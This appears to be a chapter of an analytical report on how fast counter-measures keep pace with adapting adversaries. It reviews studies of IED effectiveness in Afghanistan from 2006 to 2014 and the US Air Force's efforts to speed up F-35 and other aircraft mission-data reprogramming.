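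Tranchemontagne, a retired Navy bomb-disposal officer, especially wanted to preserve the skill of examining captured bombs. Analysts can learn most of what they need to know about a factory-made shell from one sample, because the others are identical. Homemade bombs differ even when two people follow the same instructions, and each may carry its maker's fingerprints or show the maker's soldering habits. Laboratories therefore need to examine as many as they can, which takes many people. American forces had entered Afghanistan in 2001 without any counter-bomb doctrine, and Tranchemontagne wanted them to write down what they had learned before they forgot it again.

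## Whether bombs in Afghanistan became less effective, 2006 to 2014

The American military recorded where and when bombs in Afghanistan exploded or troops found them, and what harm they did. Once it declassified these records, outside researchers could check whether the bombs became less effective while the United States was spending billions of dollars a year to defeat them. JIEDDO's auditors had been unable to establish this.

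### Bombs with no signal to jam

Jammers were less useful in Afghanistan than in Iraq. RANE's *Afghanistan Another Round in the IED Game* (2010) explains that Afghan bombers mostly used fertilizer as the explosive and often used crude triggers such as pressure plates, which have no receiver to jam. Their bombs also tended to contain less metal than Iraqi ones, which made them hard to find with hand-held mine detectors.

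JIEDDO's director, Lieutenant General Michael Oates, said in March 2011 that fertilizer bombs and pressure-plate devices accounted for 70% of attacks and remotely controlled bombs for very few (Pellerin, 2011, *Effective Bomb Attacks Decline in Afghanistan*). In declassified statistics for 2011, 47.8% of bombs were victim-operated and 21.6% were command-operated, a category that covers both wire and radio triggers (published in Small Arms Survey, 2013). The trigger was unknown for another 28.3%. Victim-operated bombs made up 67% of those with a known trigger, close to Oates's figure.

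Jammers may have discouraged radio triggers in Afghanistan as they had in Iraq, an effect that Small Arms Survey's *'Infernal Machines'* (2013) also describes. But a pressure plate is cheap and lets the bomber leave before anyone arrives, so Afghan bombers probably lost little by using one. Its main drawback for them was that the bomb exploded under whoever came along first.

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) describes several other countermeasures that led bombers to change their methods. Coalition troops pushed rollers ahead of their vehicles to set off pressure plates early, and within about a year bombers had rearranged their devices so that the roller set off a charge under the vehicle behind it. The Taliban responded to metal detectors with bombs that contained little or no metal, and in 2010 the coalition sent ground-penetrating radar to find them. Canadian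 troops had an armoured vehicle, the Nyala, that could withstand a single anti-tank mine, and the Taliban then began to use larger charges.

### Detonation and casualty rates

These examples show that both sides adapted, but not which side gained. To find out, Trebbi and colleagues analysed 94,679 events between January 2006 and November 2014. The events were 36,681 bomb explosions, 43,420 planted bombs that troops found and cleared, and 14,578 discoveries of stored bombs or materials. About 46% of the planted bombs went off. If the discoveries of stored bombs or materials also count as failures, the share is 39%.

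The researchers estimated how the chance of an explosion changed over time, adjusting for the bomb's location and the month of the year. The month matters because most full-time fighters, including the best bombmakers, left for Pakistan each winter, and bombs became less effective while they were away. For planted bombs, the researchers estimated that the chance rose by 0.2 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 5 over the whole period. Using a different statistical model, they found a small but statistically significant rise, equivalent to an increase from 37% to 40%.

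Oates had reported much better news in March 2011, when he said that the share of bomb attacks that were effective had fallen from 25% in August to 16% in January. He credited surveillance balloons, better training and more road-clearing teams. The number of road-clearing companies had grown from 12 or 13 to 75 in a year, so some of the improvement may have been real. But he was comparing the summer fighting season with midwinter, and a comparison with the previous January would have been much more informative.

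Bombs that exploded also stayed as dangerous to coalition troops as before. Trebbi and colleagues rated each explosion by its worst outcome on a four-step scale: no effect, vehicle damage, injury or death. The estimated trend for coalition forces was again too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, the share of explosions that killed or wounded someone would rise from 30% in 2006 to 32.5% in 2014. The lack of a decline is surprising because armoured vehicles became much more common during those years.

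The result held when the researchers averaged events by district and week. It also held when they allowed the trend to curve, although the coalition casualty rate then showed some short dips. Trebbi, Weese and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the journal version of the study (2020).

The records have gaps. A bomb that exploded on an empty road may have gone unnoticed. If a jammer blocked a bomb's radio signal, the bomb counts as neither an explosion nor a find unless troops later discovered it. The detonation rate can therefore miss some of the benefit of jamming, though this matters less in a war with few radio-controlled bombs.

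### Panjwai and the Afghan forces

Bombers were most active in the south and east, especially in Helmand and Kandahar provinces. Trebbi and colleagues divided the country into a grid of squares and found no region where explosions became steadily less harmful, and in many squares the harm increased. They attribute most of the regional differences to changes in who was attacked.

Panjwai, a district west of Kandahar city where the Taliban began, was an exception in that the share of planted bombs that exploded fell from more than half in 2007 to about a quarter by 2012 or 2013. Those that exploded were as deadly as before. Trebbi and colleagues link the improvement to local people turning against the Taliban, since residents who knew where bombs were could tell soldiers. The coalition had combined new equipment with foot patrols and development aid, so the records don't show how much each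 contributed.

The detonation rate in Panjwai began to fall several years before the number of attacks did. Attacks peaked around 2012, so an officer who counted only attacks would have thought the district was getting worse. Casualties per explosion would have been misleading too, since they can stay high during a successful campaign, perhaps because the remaining bombers wait for better opportunities or troops become less careful.

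Afghan forces, who usually travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, fared worse than the coalition. Their casualty rate per explosion rose significantly. The district-level estimates in the *Appendix for Insurgent Learning* amount to a rise of about 26 percentage points over the nine years. If Afghan commanders hid some of their losses, the true rise may have been steeper.

About 50% of the explosions that hit Afghan army units with coalition support caused casualties, compared with about 75% for units without it. Coalition advisers brought advanced equipment, which may explain some of the difference. But supported units may also have had safer missions, especially towards the end of the war. As Afghans replaced the departing foreign troops, the average explosion became more harmful, even where the risk to each type of unit had barely changed.

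### A model of two sides that learn from each other

Trebbi and colleagues explain the flat rates with a model in which each side learns from the other's equipment. The insurgents have an attacking capability, *AC*, and the government side has a defensive capability, *DF*. In each period, the new values are:

*AC* = *α* × (previous *AC*) + *γ* × (previous *DF*) + insurgents' investment

*DF* = *α* × (previous *DF*) + *ρ* × (previous *AC*) + government's investment

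A share *α* of capability carries over from one period to the next. The insurgents learn from the defence at rate *γ*, and the government learns from the attacks at rate *ρ*. An attack succeeds with probability *AC*/(*AC* + *DF*).

Suppose that *AC* starts at 10 and *DF* at 30, so that 25% of attacks succeed. Carry-over is 0.8. The insurgents learn at a rate of 0.3 and invest 2, while the government learns at a rate of 0.1 and invests 10.

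- The new *AC* is 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 2 = 19.
- The new *DF* is 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 + 10 = 35.

The success rate rises to 19/54, or 35%, although the government invested five times as much. Almost half of the insurgents' new capability comes from studying the defence. The government's spending was still useful, because if it had invested nothing, *DF* would have been 25 and the success rate 43%. To hold the rate at 25%, it would have had to invest 32.

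This example only illustrates the equations. In the paper's equilibrium, each side chooses its investments anticipating the other's likely response. Trebbi and colleagues solve this game for two periods, with both sides starting from zero. The insurgents' success rate stays constant only if *ρ*/*γ* equals the square of the ratio of the government's resources to the insurgents'. A government with ten times the insurgents' resources would have to learn exactly 100 times as efficiently as they do. If it learned even more efficiently, the insurgents' success rate would rise between the two periods, because they would hold back at first to avoid teaching the government too much.

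This makes a flat rate something of a coincidence in the model, and it is hard to see why it would last nine years. The model also implies that the insurgents' final success rate equals their share of the two sides' combined resources. If the government were ten times as rich, that rate would be about 9%, far below the 46% of planted bombs that exploded. The equations are more useful for showing how learning can cancel out spending than for predicting actual rates.

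### What would have happened without the spending

A flat rate can mean that the defence kept pace with bombs that would otherwise have become more dangerous, or that the new equipment achieved nothing and the bombs stayed the same. Trebbi and colleagues stress that their results don't show the money was wasted, because detonation and casualty rates would probably have risen without it.

Their model can't confirm this, because it is built on the assumption that defensive investment makes attacks less likely to succeed. The main evidence comes from cases like the Nyala, where equipment worked until bombers found a way to defeat it. In a later draft of *Insurgent Learning*, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that they can't prove quantitatively that insurgents learned to defeat the new technology. They had spent more than two years trying to get data on countermeasures declassified,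 but learned that it was too sensitive for public analysis.

The Afghan police had changed their equipment little, so the researchers assumed that without the spending, the coalition's casualty rate would have risen as fast as that of the police. By this rough estimate, the spending prevented 849 attacks that would have killed or wounded coalition troops, or about one for every 18 explosions that targeted them.

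Trebbi and colleagues put the cost at $80 billion or more, about $94 million per attack prevented. They valued each soldier saved at $10 million, a figure based on how economists compare the cost of safety measures with the deaths they prevent. With one casualty per attack, the benefit was about 10% of the cost, and with 1.5 casualties it was about 15%.

These figures, which the researchers call conjectures, could be far too high or too low. The cost seems to include armoured vehicles for Iraq, while the benefit covers only Afghanistan and leaves out any explosions that the equipment prevented altogether. Both problems make the spending look worse than it was. But counting a prevented injury as equal to a life saved makes it look better. The police are also an imperfect comparison, because they were taking over more of the fighting as the coalition left, which alone might have raised their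 casualty rate.

### The Red Queen study

*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (Johnson, Carran and colleagues, 2011) instead measured how quickly one deadly attack followed another. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. JIEDDO helped fund the research.

For each province, the researchers listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier. They then fitted a formula that manufacturers use to describe how workers speed up with practice:

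*τₙ* = *τ₁* × *n*⁻ᵇ

Here *τ₁* is the interval between the first two fatal days and *τₙ* is the *n*th interval. If the first interval is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the 4th interval is 50 days and the 25th is 20. A larger *b* means the intervals shrink faster, and a negative *b* means they grow.

Johnson and colleagues explain *b* as the result of a race between the insurgents and the military. Suppose a coin toss decides which side gains a step after each fatal day. Luck will put one side ahead, and after *n* tosses the typical lead is proportional to the square root of *n*. If fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the insurgents' lead, the intervals between them shrink with *b* = 0.5. If the military never adapts, the insurgents' lead grows after every fatal day and *b* is 1. If the military quickly cancels each gain, *b* is close to zero.

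Only about half of the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve, and their values were scattered around 0.5. The researchers assume that the military was ahead in the other provinces.

They also found that *b* was closely related to the first interval:

*b* = 0.91 × log₁₀(*τ₁*) − 1.25

The fit was close, with an *R*² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect). Under this formula, provinces with first intervals of 30, 100 and 300 days would have tenth intervals of 24, 27 and 30 days. Johnson and colleagues think provinces may have converged because insurgents faced the same enemy and copied tactics that had worked elsewhere.

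The curve fitting could account for some of this pattern. When data are noisy, a fitted curve that starts too high by chance also tends to fall too steeply, which links a long first interval to a large *b*. Provinces with a similar average pace of attacks could therefore appear to follow a common law of escalation even if their insurgents had learned nothing from one another.

Johnson and colleagues used the formula to predict later fatal days in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah from the first interval alone. These predictions were fairly close, but the worst ones elsewhere were right only to within an order of magnitude. The blog post *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my* objects that the version published in Science was mostly curve fitting, with almost no testing on held-out data. The earlier paper did leave out each province when estimating the formula used to predict it, but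 the researchers already had all the data when they chose the method, so this was an easier test than forecasting future attacks.

The Science version also found that fatal bomb attacks escalated more slowly than other attacks. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* quotes the researchers' view that this "suggests that the coalition military counteradapts to IEDs better than to other threats". That would be encouraging for JIEDDO, but insurgents may have expanded their use of guns and rockets faster than their use of bombs. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who had studied similar data, told the magazine that the number of militants might explain the pattern better than learning.

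*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a political scientist's critique published by The Monkey Cage, points out that the study's data cover little of the war. The study used 440 fatal bomb attacks in Afghanistan, about 2% of the 21,000 or more bombs that had exploded or been found by then, and left out attacks on Afghan forces and civilians. The researchers ruled out political events and troop increases as explanations largely by comparing the days of fatal attacks with published timelines, including Wikipedia's.

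Leaving out so many attacks matters because, as in Iraq, insurgents can cause more deaths simply by planting more bombs. The quickening pace in the Red Queen study is therefore compatible with the flat rates that Trebbi and colleagues found.

### Shell's account of how the bombs won

Jason Shell, a Navy bomb-disposal officer who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, was more positive about finding bombs but more pessimistic about the outcome. In *How the IED Won* (2017), he writes that in both wars the share of bombs troops found and cleared rose from 40% in the earliest months to 60% by the end of 2011.

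Shell's increase seems to conflict with the flat detonation rate. Some of the improvement may have come before 2006, when the records that Trebbi and colleagues used begin. The two sources may also have counted cleared bombs differently. In those records, troops cleared 54% of planted bombs, or 61% if stored bombs and materials are included, so a change in definition could account for about a third of Shell's increase.

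A coalition statement from July 2011 gives a figure in between. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, in the previous three months troops had found 56% of bombs before they exploded, up 5% on a year earlier. But the total number of bombs had grown by more than 20%, so more exploded than the year before.

Shell also compared attacks with casualties. In Iraq, the number of attacks per casualty rose from 5 to 20. In Afghanistan, it fell from 14 to 11 by 2010, so each attack caused about 27% more casualties on average. After that, the surge of American troops brought more foot patrols, and casualties from bombs jumped.

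The foot patrols may explain why the coalition casualty rate per explosion stayed flat. Better vehicles could have made their passengers much safer while more soldiers patrolled on foot. The target categories in *Insurgent Learning* don't separate the two groups, so the flat average could mask an improvement in vehicle protection.

Coalition casualties from bombs later fell mainly because Afghan forces took over the fighting and much of the danger that came with it. Those forces had less protection, and bomb attacks on them rose by 124% in 2012.

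Bombers kept a financial advantage even when their attacks became much less likely to cause casualties. Shell mentions a $265 bomb that could disable a $525,000 armoured vehicle. At that price, the fourfold increase in attacks per casualty in Iraq would have raised insurgents' spending on bombs from $1,325 to $5,300 per casualty. Shell concludes that countermeasures saved lives but gave insurgents little reason to abandon bombs, and that JIEDDO was more successful at increasing the risk to the people who made and planted them.

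### A control group for a secret tactic

It is easier to measure the effect of a countermeasure that is sometimes switched off. *Counter-IED Analysis*, in which the American research organization CNA describes its own work, gives an example from Iraq in 2004. The military was considering cancelling an expensive secret tactic, and a Marine officer asked CNA's analysts whether it was saving lives. He had four months of data on when bombs had exploded, with and without the tactic in use.

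The analyst Ed Michlovich estimated how many explosions would have happened without the tactic. He removed the periods when it was in use from the data and had a computer fill the gaps by drawing at random from what remained. He repeated this 1,000 times.

Suppose, for example, that the tactic was in use on 30 of 120 days, and that 40 bombs exploded on those days and 180 on the other 90, or two a day. Random draws of 30 days from those 90 will average about 60 explosions. If only 5 of 1,000 draws have 40 or fewer, chance is an unlikely explanation for the lower number.

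Michlovich's simulated numbers were repeatedly higher than the actual ones. He recommended expanding the tactic, and the military tripled its scope. CNA doesn't give the size of the effect or name the tactic, so outsiders can't check the result.

The method's accuracy also depends on why commanders used the tactic at some times and not at others. If they had used it mainly on quiet days, it would have looked effective even if it did nothing. If they had saved it for the most dangerous days, the estimate would have understated its benefit. Choosing the days at random, as in the continuous trials that Morse and Kimball recommended in 1951, would have solved this problem. But bombers might still have waited for a day without the tactic, and the comparison would then have counted postponed explosions as prevented ones.

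### What each design can show

| Study | Comparison | What it can show | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trebbi and colleagues | Bombs in earlier and later years | Whether the average bomb became less effective | Whether the defence kept pace or had no effect |
| Johnson and colleagues | Successive intervals between fatal days | Whether deadly attacks became more frequent | Whether insurgents improved or just grew in number |
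| Shell | National totals at different stages of each war | How the overall odds and costs changed | How much was due to equipment |
| CNA | Periods with and without one tactic | Whether fewer bombs exploded while it was in use | Whether the benefit lasted once bombers adapted |

To measure how long a countermeasure stays useful, researchers would need to combine CNA's approach with detailed records like those from Afghanistan. They could make the kind of comparison that was possible with JIEDDO's robots, but district by district and over several years. If the countermeasure worked and bombers then found a way around it, the detonation rate would fall and later rise again. The time between the fall and the rise would be a direct measure of the enemy change interval. However, researchers would need delivery dates, which the American military has kept secret.

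## Mission data for the F-35 and other aircraft, 2010 to 2026

The American military kept the delivery dates of its counter-bomb equipment secret, but the Pentagon's test office has published years of criticism of the laboratory that updates the F-35 fighter's mission data. Its reports describe the equipment the laboratory lacked and roughly how long it took to produce a new file. Details of the aircraft's performance against modern air defences remain classified.

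### What the F-35's mission data controls

In an older fighter, the threat library mainly serves the warning receiver, so a missing entry doesn't affect the aircraft's other sensors. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the fiscal 2017 report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), explains that the F-35's mission data also determine how its sensors search. The aircraft needs the data to combine what different sensors detect and to tell enemy radars from friendly ones.

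The mission data includes a scan schedule, which divides time between the F-35's radar and the receivers that listen for enemy signals. In a simplified example, a receiver listens to one band for 10 milliseconds in every second, and an enemy radar's beam sweeps across the aircraft for 20 milliseconds about every four seconds. If the timings are unrelated, the receiver has about a 3% chance of catching each sweep and will take a little over two minutes on average to detect the radar. Listening for 100 milliseconds in every second raises the chance to 12% and cuts the average wait to about half a minute, but leaves less time for other bands. A programmer who doesn't know which bands the enemy uses can therefore write a schedule that makes the aircraft miss a radar, even if its library describes that radar perfectly.

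Vedula and colleagues write that aircraft of the F-35's generation need orders of magnitude more data than older aircraft to make full use of their electronics.

### How the laboratory builds and tests a file

The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida produces the F-35's operational data as sets of mission data files, each for one part of the world. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, supplies a first set with each new software version, but only for early testing. The laboratory then builds one set for testing and training in the United States and one for each region where F-35s might fight. Block 3F, which the Pentagon planned as the first software version with full combat capability, needed five sets.

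To test a set of mission data, engineers use signal generators to feed imitation radar signals into the F-35's electronics. They check whether the equipment detects, identifies and locates each radar. Test squadrons then fly with the new data. The laboratory uploads the finished set to a system that transmits it to units. Unit commanders decide whether to load it under the formal procedure that covers other Air Force aircraft.

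The 513th Electronic Warfare Squadron, which has Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps members, runs the American laboratory. Australia and Britain have their own squadrons at the same base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. Those squadrons began as the Australian, Canadian and United Kingdom Reprogramming Laboratory, and they develop and check F-35 mission data files for their own forces, much as the American laboratory does.

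### Too few signal generators

In 2012 the Pentagon recognized that the American laboratory needed better equipment and budgeted $45 million. A 2014 study for the F-35 program concluded that each of the laboratory's two test lines needed 16 to 20 upgraded channels for generating signals. With fewer, engineers could not reproduce a modern air defence, in which several missile systems and many supporting radars transmit at once. A mission data file can pass a test against one radar and still fail when the aircraft must separate that radar's pulses from dozens of others.

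The program failed to order the equipment in time. J. Michael Gilmore, who headed the test office, told the Senate in April 2016 that the upgrades would not be complete until late 2019 at the earliest. He warned that without them, American F-35s would be at "substantial risk of failure" against the modern threats that justified the $400 billion program (Gilmore, 2016). He also said that the laboratory for partner nations would be more capable than the American one when the F-35's main operational tests were due.

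The laboratory rehearsed an urgent update that year, working normal hours but using all available resources. The work took twice as many hours as the Air Force standard for rapidly reprogramming a mature system, which programmers of older aircraft routinely met. Observers blamed both missing hardware and analysis tools not designed for operational use. The staff also had no quick way to find ambiguities in the data, such as overlapping entries for two radars.

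New file sets for whole regions took far longer. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2017 that the laboratory needed several months to create and check each one. DOT&E expected the first set for Block 3F to take 12 to 15 months, with the others following about every three months. The detailed schedule in the same report was slower, with one set due in July 2018 and the other four between December 2018 and December 2019. Lockheed Martin began delivering Block 3F aircraft in September 2017 with early, partly tested data. Under the detailed schedule, the first region would have a finished set 15 months after those deliveries began, and all regions would have one after 27 months.

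Conditions then improved somewhat. The laboratory received better programming tools in 2018, and in 2019 it increased the number of high-quality signal channels on each test line from three to eight, still no more than half the number the 2014 study had recommended. It also held an emergency exercise in 2019, in which staff worked around the clock until they had produced a file set and uploaded it for transmission. DOT&E's fiscal 2019 report describes the exercise but omits how long it took, so it can't be compared with the 2016 result. The exercise also ended at the upload, before any squadron had to receive or load the data.

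A year later the F-35 program cut funding for test flights with new data, which left mostly laboratory tests that DOT&E considered inadequate. The office also found that the laboratory was falling behind the program's plan to update the aircraft's software every six months. The laboratory had to support several versions of the aircraft's hardware at once, and each software version needed its own programming tools. Defense Daily (2022) quotes a restricted DOT&E report for fiscal 2021, in which the office found that necessary upgrades to the laboratory and other test facilities were still not fully funded or scheduled in time.

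DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, doesn't mention the laboratory or mission data, so it doesn't show whether the shortages have continued. It describes severe delays to the aircraft's own software. One version had spent more than 45 months in flight testing and still hadn't reached regular squadrons, and the program fielded no new combat capability that year. Slow software releases give the laboratory fewer new versions to support, but they also make it more tempting to use mission data as a stopgap for faults in the code, as programmers of other aircraft have done.

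The test office's findings are strong evidence that the laboratory lacked equipment and worked slowly, but weaker evidence of what would have happened in combat, because an imperfect file may still identify the most dangerous radars. Even the Air Force has trouble judging this. Colonel Joshua Koslov, who commanded the unit responsible for reprogramming, complained in 2023 that the service's inspectors had no way to check whether an F-35's electronic warfare equipment was ready, because nobody had written one into the aircraft's requirements.

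### Estimates for each step

Vedula and colleagues studied the whole process, from intercepting a signal to loading an update, for fighters including the F-16 and F-35. They used interviews, an analysis of the process and two imagined missions set in Kaliningrad and the Arctic. They asked the specialists responsible for each step how long it took usually, at best and at worst, but didn't time the work themselves.

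The estimates for a mission data file were:

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Process it automatically | A few seconds | A few seconds | A few minutes |
| Analyse it | An hour or less | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Store it where others can find it | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Work out how to recognize the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
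| Write the update | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Load it | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

The best case is an emergency update for a single radar that takes priority over all other work. The average case is a routine update, and the worst is a low-priority update with problems such as a broken computer or an absent specialist. Testing mission data adds some hours, while a change to the aircraft's main software needs months of testing.

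The steps add up to roughly two weeks for an emergency update. A routine update takes a little over seven months, not counting the time to intercept the signal. The specialists themselves estimated that the whole process could take weeks or months, even for a high-priority update for a known threat. The interviews whose dates the study gives took place between November 2020 and May 2021, so the figures describe the process before later reforms.

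Vedula and colleagues found that much of the delay came from people waiting for other people. There are too few analysts, engineers and maintenance crews, and they do many of the steps by hand. Test computers are also scarce and slow, so finished work waits in a queue. Automating one step mostly moves the queue to the next. For example, if intelligence officers send in twice as many signals, the specialists who model the radars will have a longer backlog.

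Some useful data also never reach the programmers. A fighter flying close to an enemy radar may pick up a signal that no intelligence aircraft could get close enough to detect, but many aircraft have no equipment for storing it. Even when a recording exists, classification rules or a manufacturer's contract may prevent the Air Force from sharing it. Some of these restrictions protect real secrets, while others remain because nobody thought to ask for the data when signing the contract.

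The researchers estimate that further automation could make parts of the current process up to ten times faster, cutting some steps from months to days. That would be enough for many older radars, which change slowly. But their main conclusion is that the most adaptable radars require a response within seconds to minutes, which the current process can't deliver however well people run it. They therefore recommend working towards aircraft that analyse new signals and reprogram themselves in flight.

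Vedula and colleagues base their case for such short times on what radars can do or soon could do, not on a count of how often enemies have changed signals in the middle of a battle. A radar that can produce a new waveform every few seconds may not do so constantly, since its operators also need to track targets and work with other equipment. Vedula and colleagues also argue that reprogramming has to be faster than the alternatives. Crews and intelligence staff can share a warning and coordinate an attack on a radar within a few dozen minutes, so a slower update may arrive after others have dealt with the threat.

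### The goal of three hours

In June 2021 the Air Force brought most of its reprogramming organizations together in a new unit at Eglin, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing. The wing says its duties include emergency reprogramming for combat aircraft in wartime. By 2023 it was updating more than 70 types of aircraft and other equipment, some decades old.

Koslov, the wing's commander at the time, told reporters in September 2023 that the Air Force had been updating F-15s and B-52s every three months. On that schedule, if an enemy makes a change at a random time, the correction reaches aircraft about 45 days later on average, even if programmers finish it immediately. Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) reports that Koslov's goal, which he called a "moonshot," was for the wing to send out an update within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat anywhere in the world.

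In those three hours, the pilot's unit would have to send its recordings to Florida. Specialists there, with help from AI, would analyse the signal, choose a response, write a new file in the format each aircraft needs and send the files to units around the world. Koslov said there was no way yet to move the recordings fast enough, because they would run to terabytes. Sending one terabyte in an hour takes a steady connection of about 2.2 gigabits per second, which is hard to guarantee from a remote island while an enemy is trying to jam it.

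Koslov didn't expect to handle every signal this quickly. He wanted to save the three-hour effort for the most dangerous surprises, such as radar modes that China might reveal only on the first night of a war. The wing would get its best recordings from F-35s and B-21 bombers, which would fly the riskiest missions, and use those recordings to update older aircraft as well.

He also wanted to keep the programmers in Florida, because there are too few of them to station some with every squadron in the Pacific. Vedula and colleagues, by contrast, recommend that the Air Force develop ways to update files within the region where aircraft are fighting. A central laboratory uses scarce specialists more efficiently and can share one squadron's discovery with everyone, but it can't help a base that has lost its connection. Local teams could still correct a wrong entry there, although they would have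 less equipment to test the correction.

### The update that nobody loaded

In 2023 Koslov described a recent Red Flag, a large air combat exercise, in which a unit of older fighters met a simulated threat that wasn't in its mission data files. The unit "lost" several aircraft. Its intelligence staff sent recordings to Eglin, where programmers produced a corrected file in time for the next day's mission. But the unit didn't know the file had arrived, so nobody loaded it, and the same threat "shot down" more of its aircraft. The wing then told the unit about the file, ground crews loaded it, and the unit avoided those losses on the third day.

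The programmers finished the update overnight, far faster than the two-week estimate for an emergency. But the file protected the pilots only once it was on the aircraft, so for them the update took two days. If the enemy had changed its radar every three days, prompt loading would have protected the unit on two of every three days. The delay caused by the missed message would have cut that to one day in three.

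An exercise with a few missions can't establish how often this happens. The unit may also have flown better on the third day because it had already met the threat twice. But Vedula and colleagues had found the same weakness in their interviews. Units receive a generic notice that an update exists, then have to fetch it from a classified network and decide whether it applies to their aircraft and region. The intelligence staff who could help are often few and junior. The researchers suggest a system that automatically sends each unit the right file, much as a phone receives updates.

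Koslov's three hours end when the wing transmits the file, so they exclude the time units take to load it. Suppose an enemy changes a radar every five days. If the wing met its goal and units loaded the file immediately, they would have working protection about 98% of the time. If loading took another 48 hours, the best case in the interviews, the share would fall to about 58%. Cutting the wing's own work from three hours to one would then add less than two percentage points, while cutting loading time from 48 hours to 24 would add 20.

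### Trials of faster updates

The wing has tried to save time by testing less. Aronson, in *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, describes a process called Agile Integrated Reprogramming, in which programmers give a commander a file with an assessment of the risk that it contains faults. The commander then decides whether to use it at once or wait for further tests. If a new radar is shooting down an aircraft every day and the remaining tests would take four days, waiting is a poor choice unless the untested file is likely to cause even greater losses. Waiting may be better if the radar is rarely on and a fault could make the aircraft jam friendly signals.

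A squadron from the wing tried parts of this process in several large exercises, up to Red Flag 23-1. Aronson reports no times or error rates, so it is unclear how much testing the squadron left out or whether any faulty files got through. Commanders would need those figures to judge the risk assessments. If programmers rate files as having a 5% chance of a serious fault, about one in 20 of those files should have one.

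Other trials tested ways to deliver mission data to aircraft. In one over Nevada, an F-16 received a new mission data file by satellite from a laboratory hundreds of miles away and loaded it in flight. The pilot could then correctly identify a threat that the aircraft's systems could not have identified at takeoff. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *F-16 receives in-flight software update during recent flight test* reports that engineers wrote new display software but changed no hardware, and that much of the F-16 fleet could therefore use the method. The account doesn't give the transfer time or the time the laboratory needed to prepare the file.

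A 2022 test with an E-3G surveillance aircraft was more demanding because it also included analysing the signals. The crew recorded signals over Texas and sent them by satellite to a squadron at Eglin. Henley (2022) reports in *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes* that within an hour, specialists there had analysed the recordings, corrected faults in the data and sent back a file for the crew to load during the same flight. This was well under the three-hour goal that Koslov announced the next year.

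The E-3G test is the best evidence that a three-hour turnaround is possible, but it was planned and involved only one aircraft, with a working satellite connection. In a war, the specialists on the ground might receive recordings from dozens of aircraft at once and have to prepare files for many types of aircraft. The E-3G also uses its receivers mainly to warn and inform other aircraft, whereas a fighter's file may control the fighter's jamming, so its programmers have more to check.

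Loading mission data in flight could prevent a repeat of the Red Flag mistake, since the crew would receive the file directly. It would also give squadrons less time to notice that a file was wrong. The Air Force would have to decide who may approve such an update, and whether a pilot should be able to return to the old file if the new one causes problems.

The F-35's best published result came from a deployment in 2024, when the Navy ordered the carrier Abraham Lincoln, with a Marine F-35 squadron aboard, from the western Pacific to the Middle East. The squadron needed data for a different set of radars. *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (Smith, 2024) reports that Navy and Air Force teams produced a file with more than 100 intelligence changes in half the usual time. Smith doesn't give the number of days, but the commander of the 513th Electronic Warfare Squadron, which runs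 the laboratory at Eglin, said the team had "cut days off" the timeline. This suggests that the usual time was now days or weeks. That would be a large improvement on the several months the laboratory had needed for a regional set in 2017, although some of the difference may come from updating an existing file rather than building a new one.

The teams were also responding to a change in the ship's orders, which they learned of as soon as the Navy made it. An enemy would not have announced a change, so detecting it would have added to the turnaround. Trimble's Aviation Week article *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* describes plans to test a system that could update an F-35 within hours of the jet detecting a new radar signal, instead of days or weeks.

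In late 2024, Colonel Larry Fenner, who had taken over the wing that July, was still looking for tools to automate the first stage of analysis. Aircraft normally brought their recordings home, and engineers in the United States then searched them for unusual signals. Fenner wanted software to do this search, eventually on the aircraft itself, so that the engineers could start work before it landed. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he had seen promising products but was "not sold yet". He could recommend a tool but had no authority to buy it. He declined to say how long the wing's updates were taking, so outsiders can't tell how close it had come to three hours.

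### Allies that depend on American updates

Koslov said in 2023 that the wing kept equipment up to date for 27 countries and reprogrammed "every single F-35 in the world", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force spectrum wing activates new unit focused on reprogramming mission data*. Koslov was either overlooking or including the work of the Australian and British squadrons at Eglin, which make their own files, though they do so on an American base.

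Sharing helps small air forces because each could hardly afford its own signal generators and radar specialists, and would intercept far fewer enemy signals than the United States does. It also helps the other users. If a Norwegian F-35 records a new Russian radar mode, a common organization can pass the correction to all of them.

Allies also have to wait their turn under this arrangement. In a war with China, the wing would put the most urgent American needs first, and a European air force facing a different threat might have its request marked as routine. If the United States withheld updates for political reasons, an ally's F-35s could still fly, but their files would go out of date as enemies changed their radars. Protection would decline gradually, and the decline would be hard to measure because the ally might not learn that an entry was wrong until it lost an aircraft. Having its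 own laboratory would reduce this risk only if the ally also had access to the aircraft's programming tools and a supply of fresh intelligence.

Ukraine has needed similar help with much older equipment. In August 2024 the wing announced that it had reprogrammed the ALQ-131 jamming pods for F-16s that Denmark and Norway were giving to Ukraine. The two donors supplied data on the pods because the American squadron that did the work had not dealt with that version before. Russian crews could change their radars as soon as they noticed the jamming, and Ukraine would then need another update from abroad.

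## Drones, guided weapons and jamming in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

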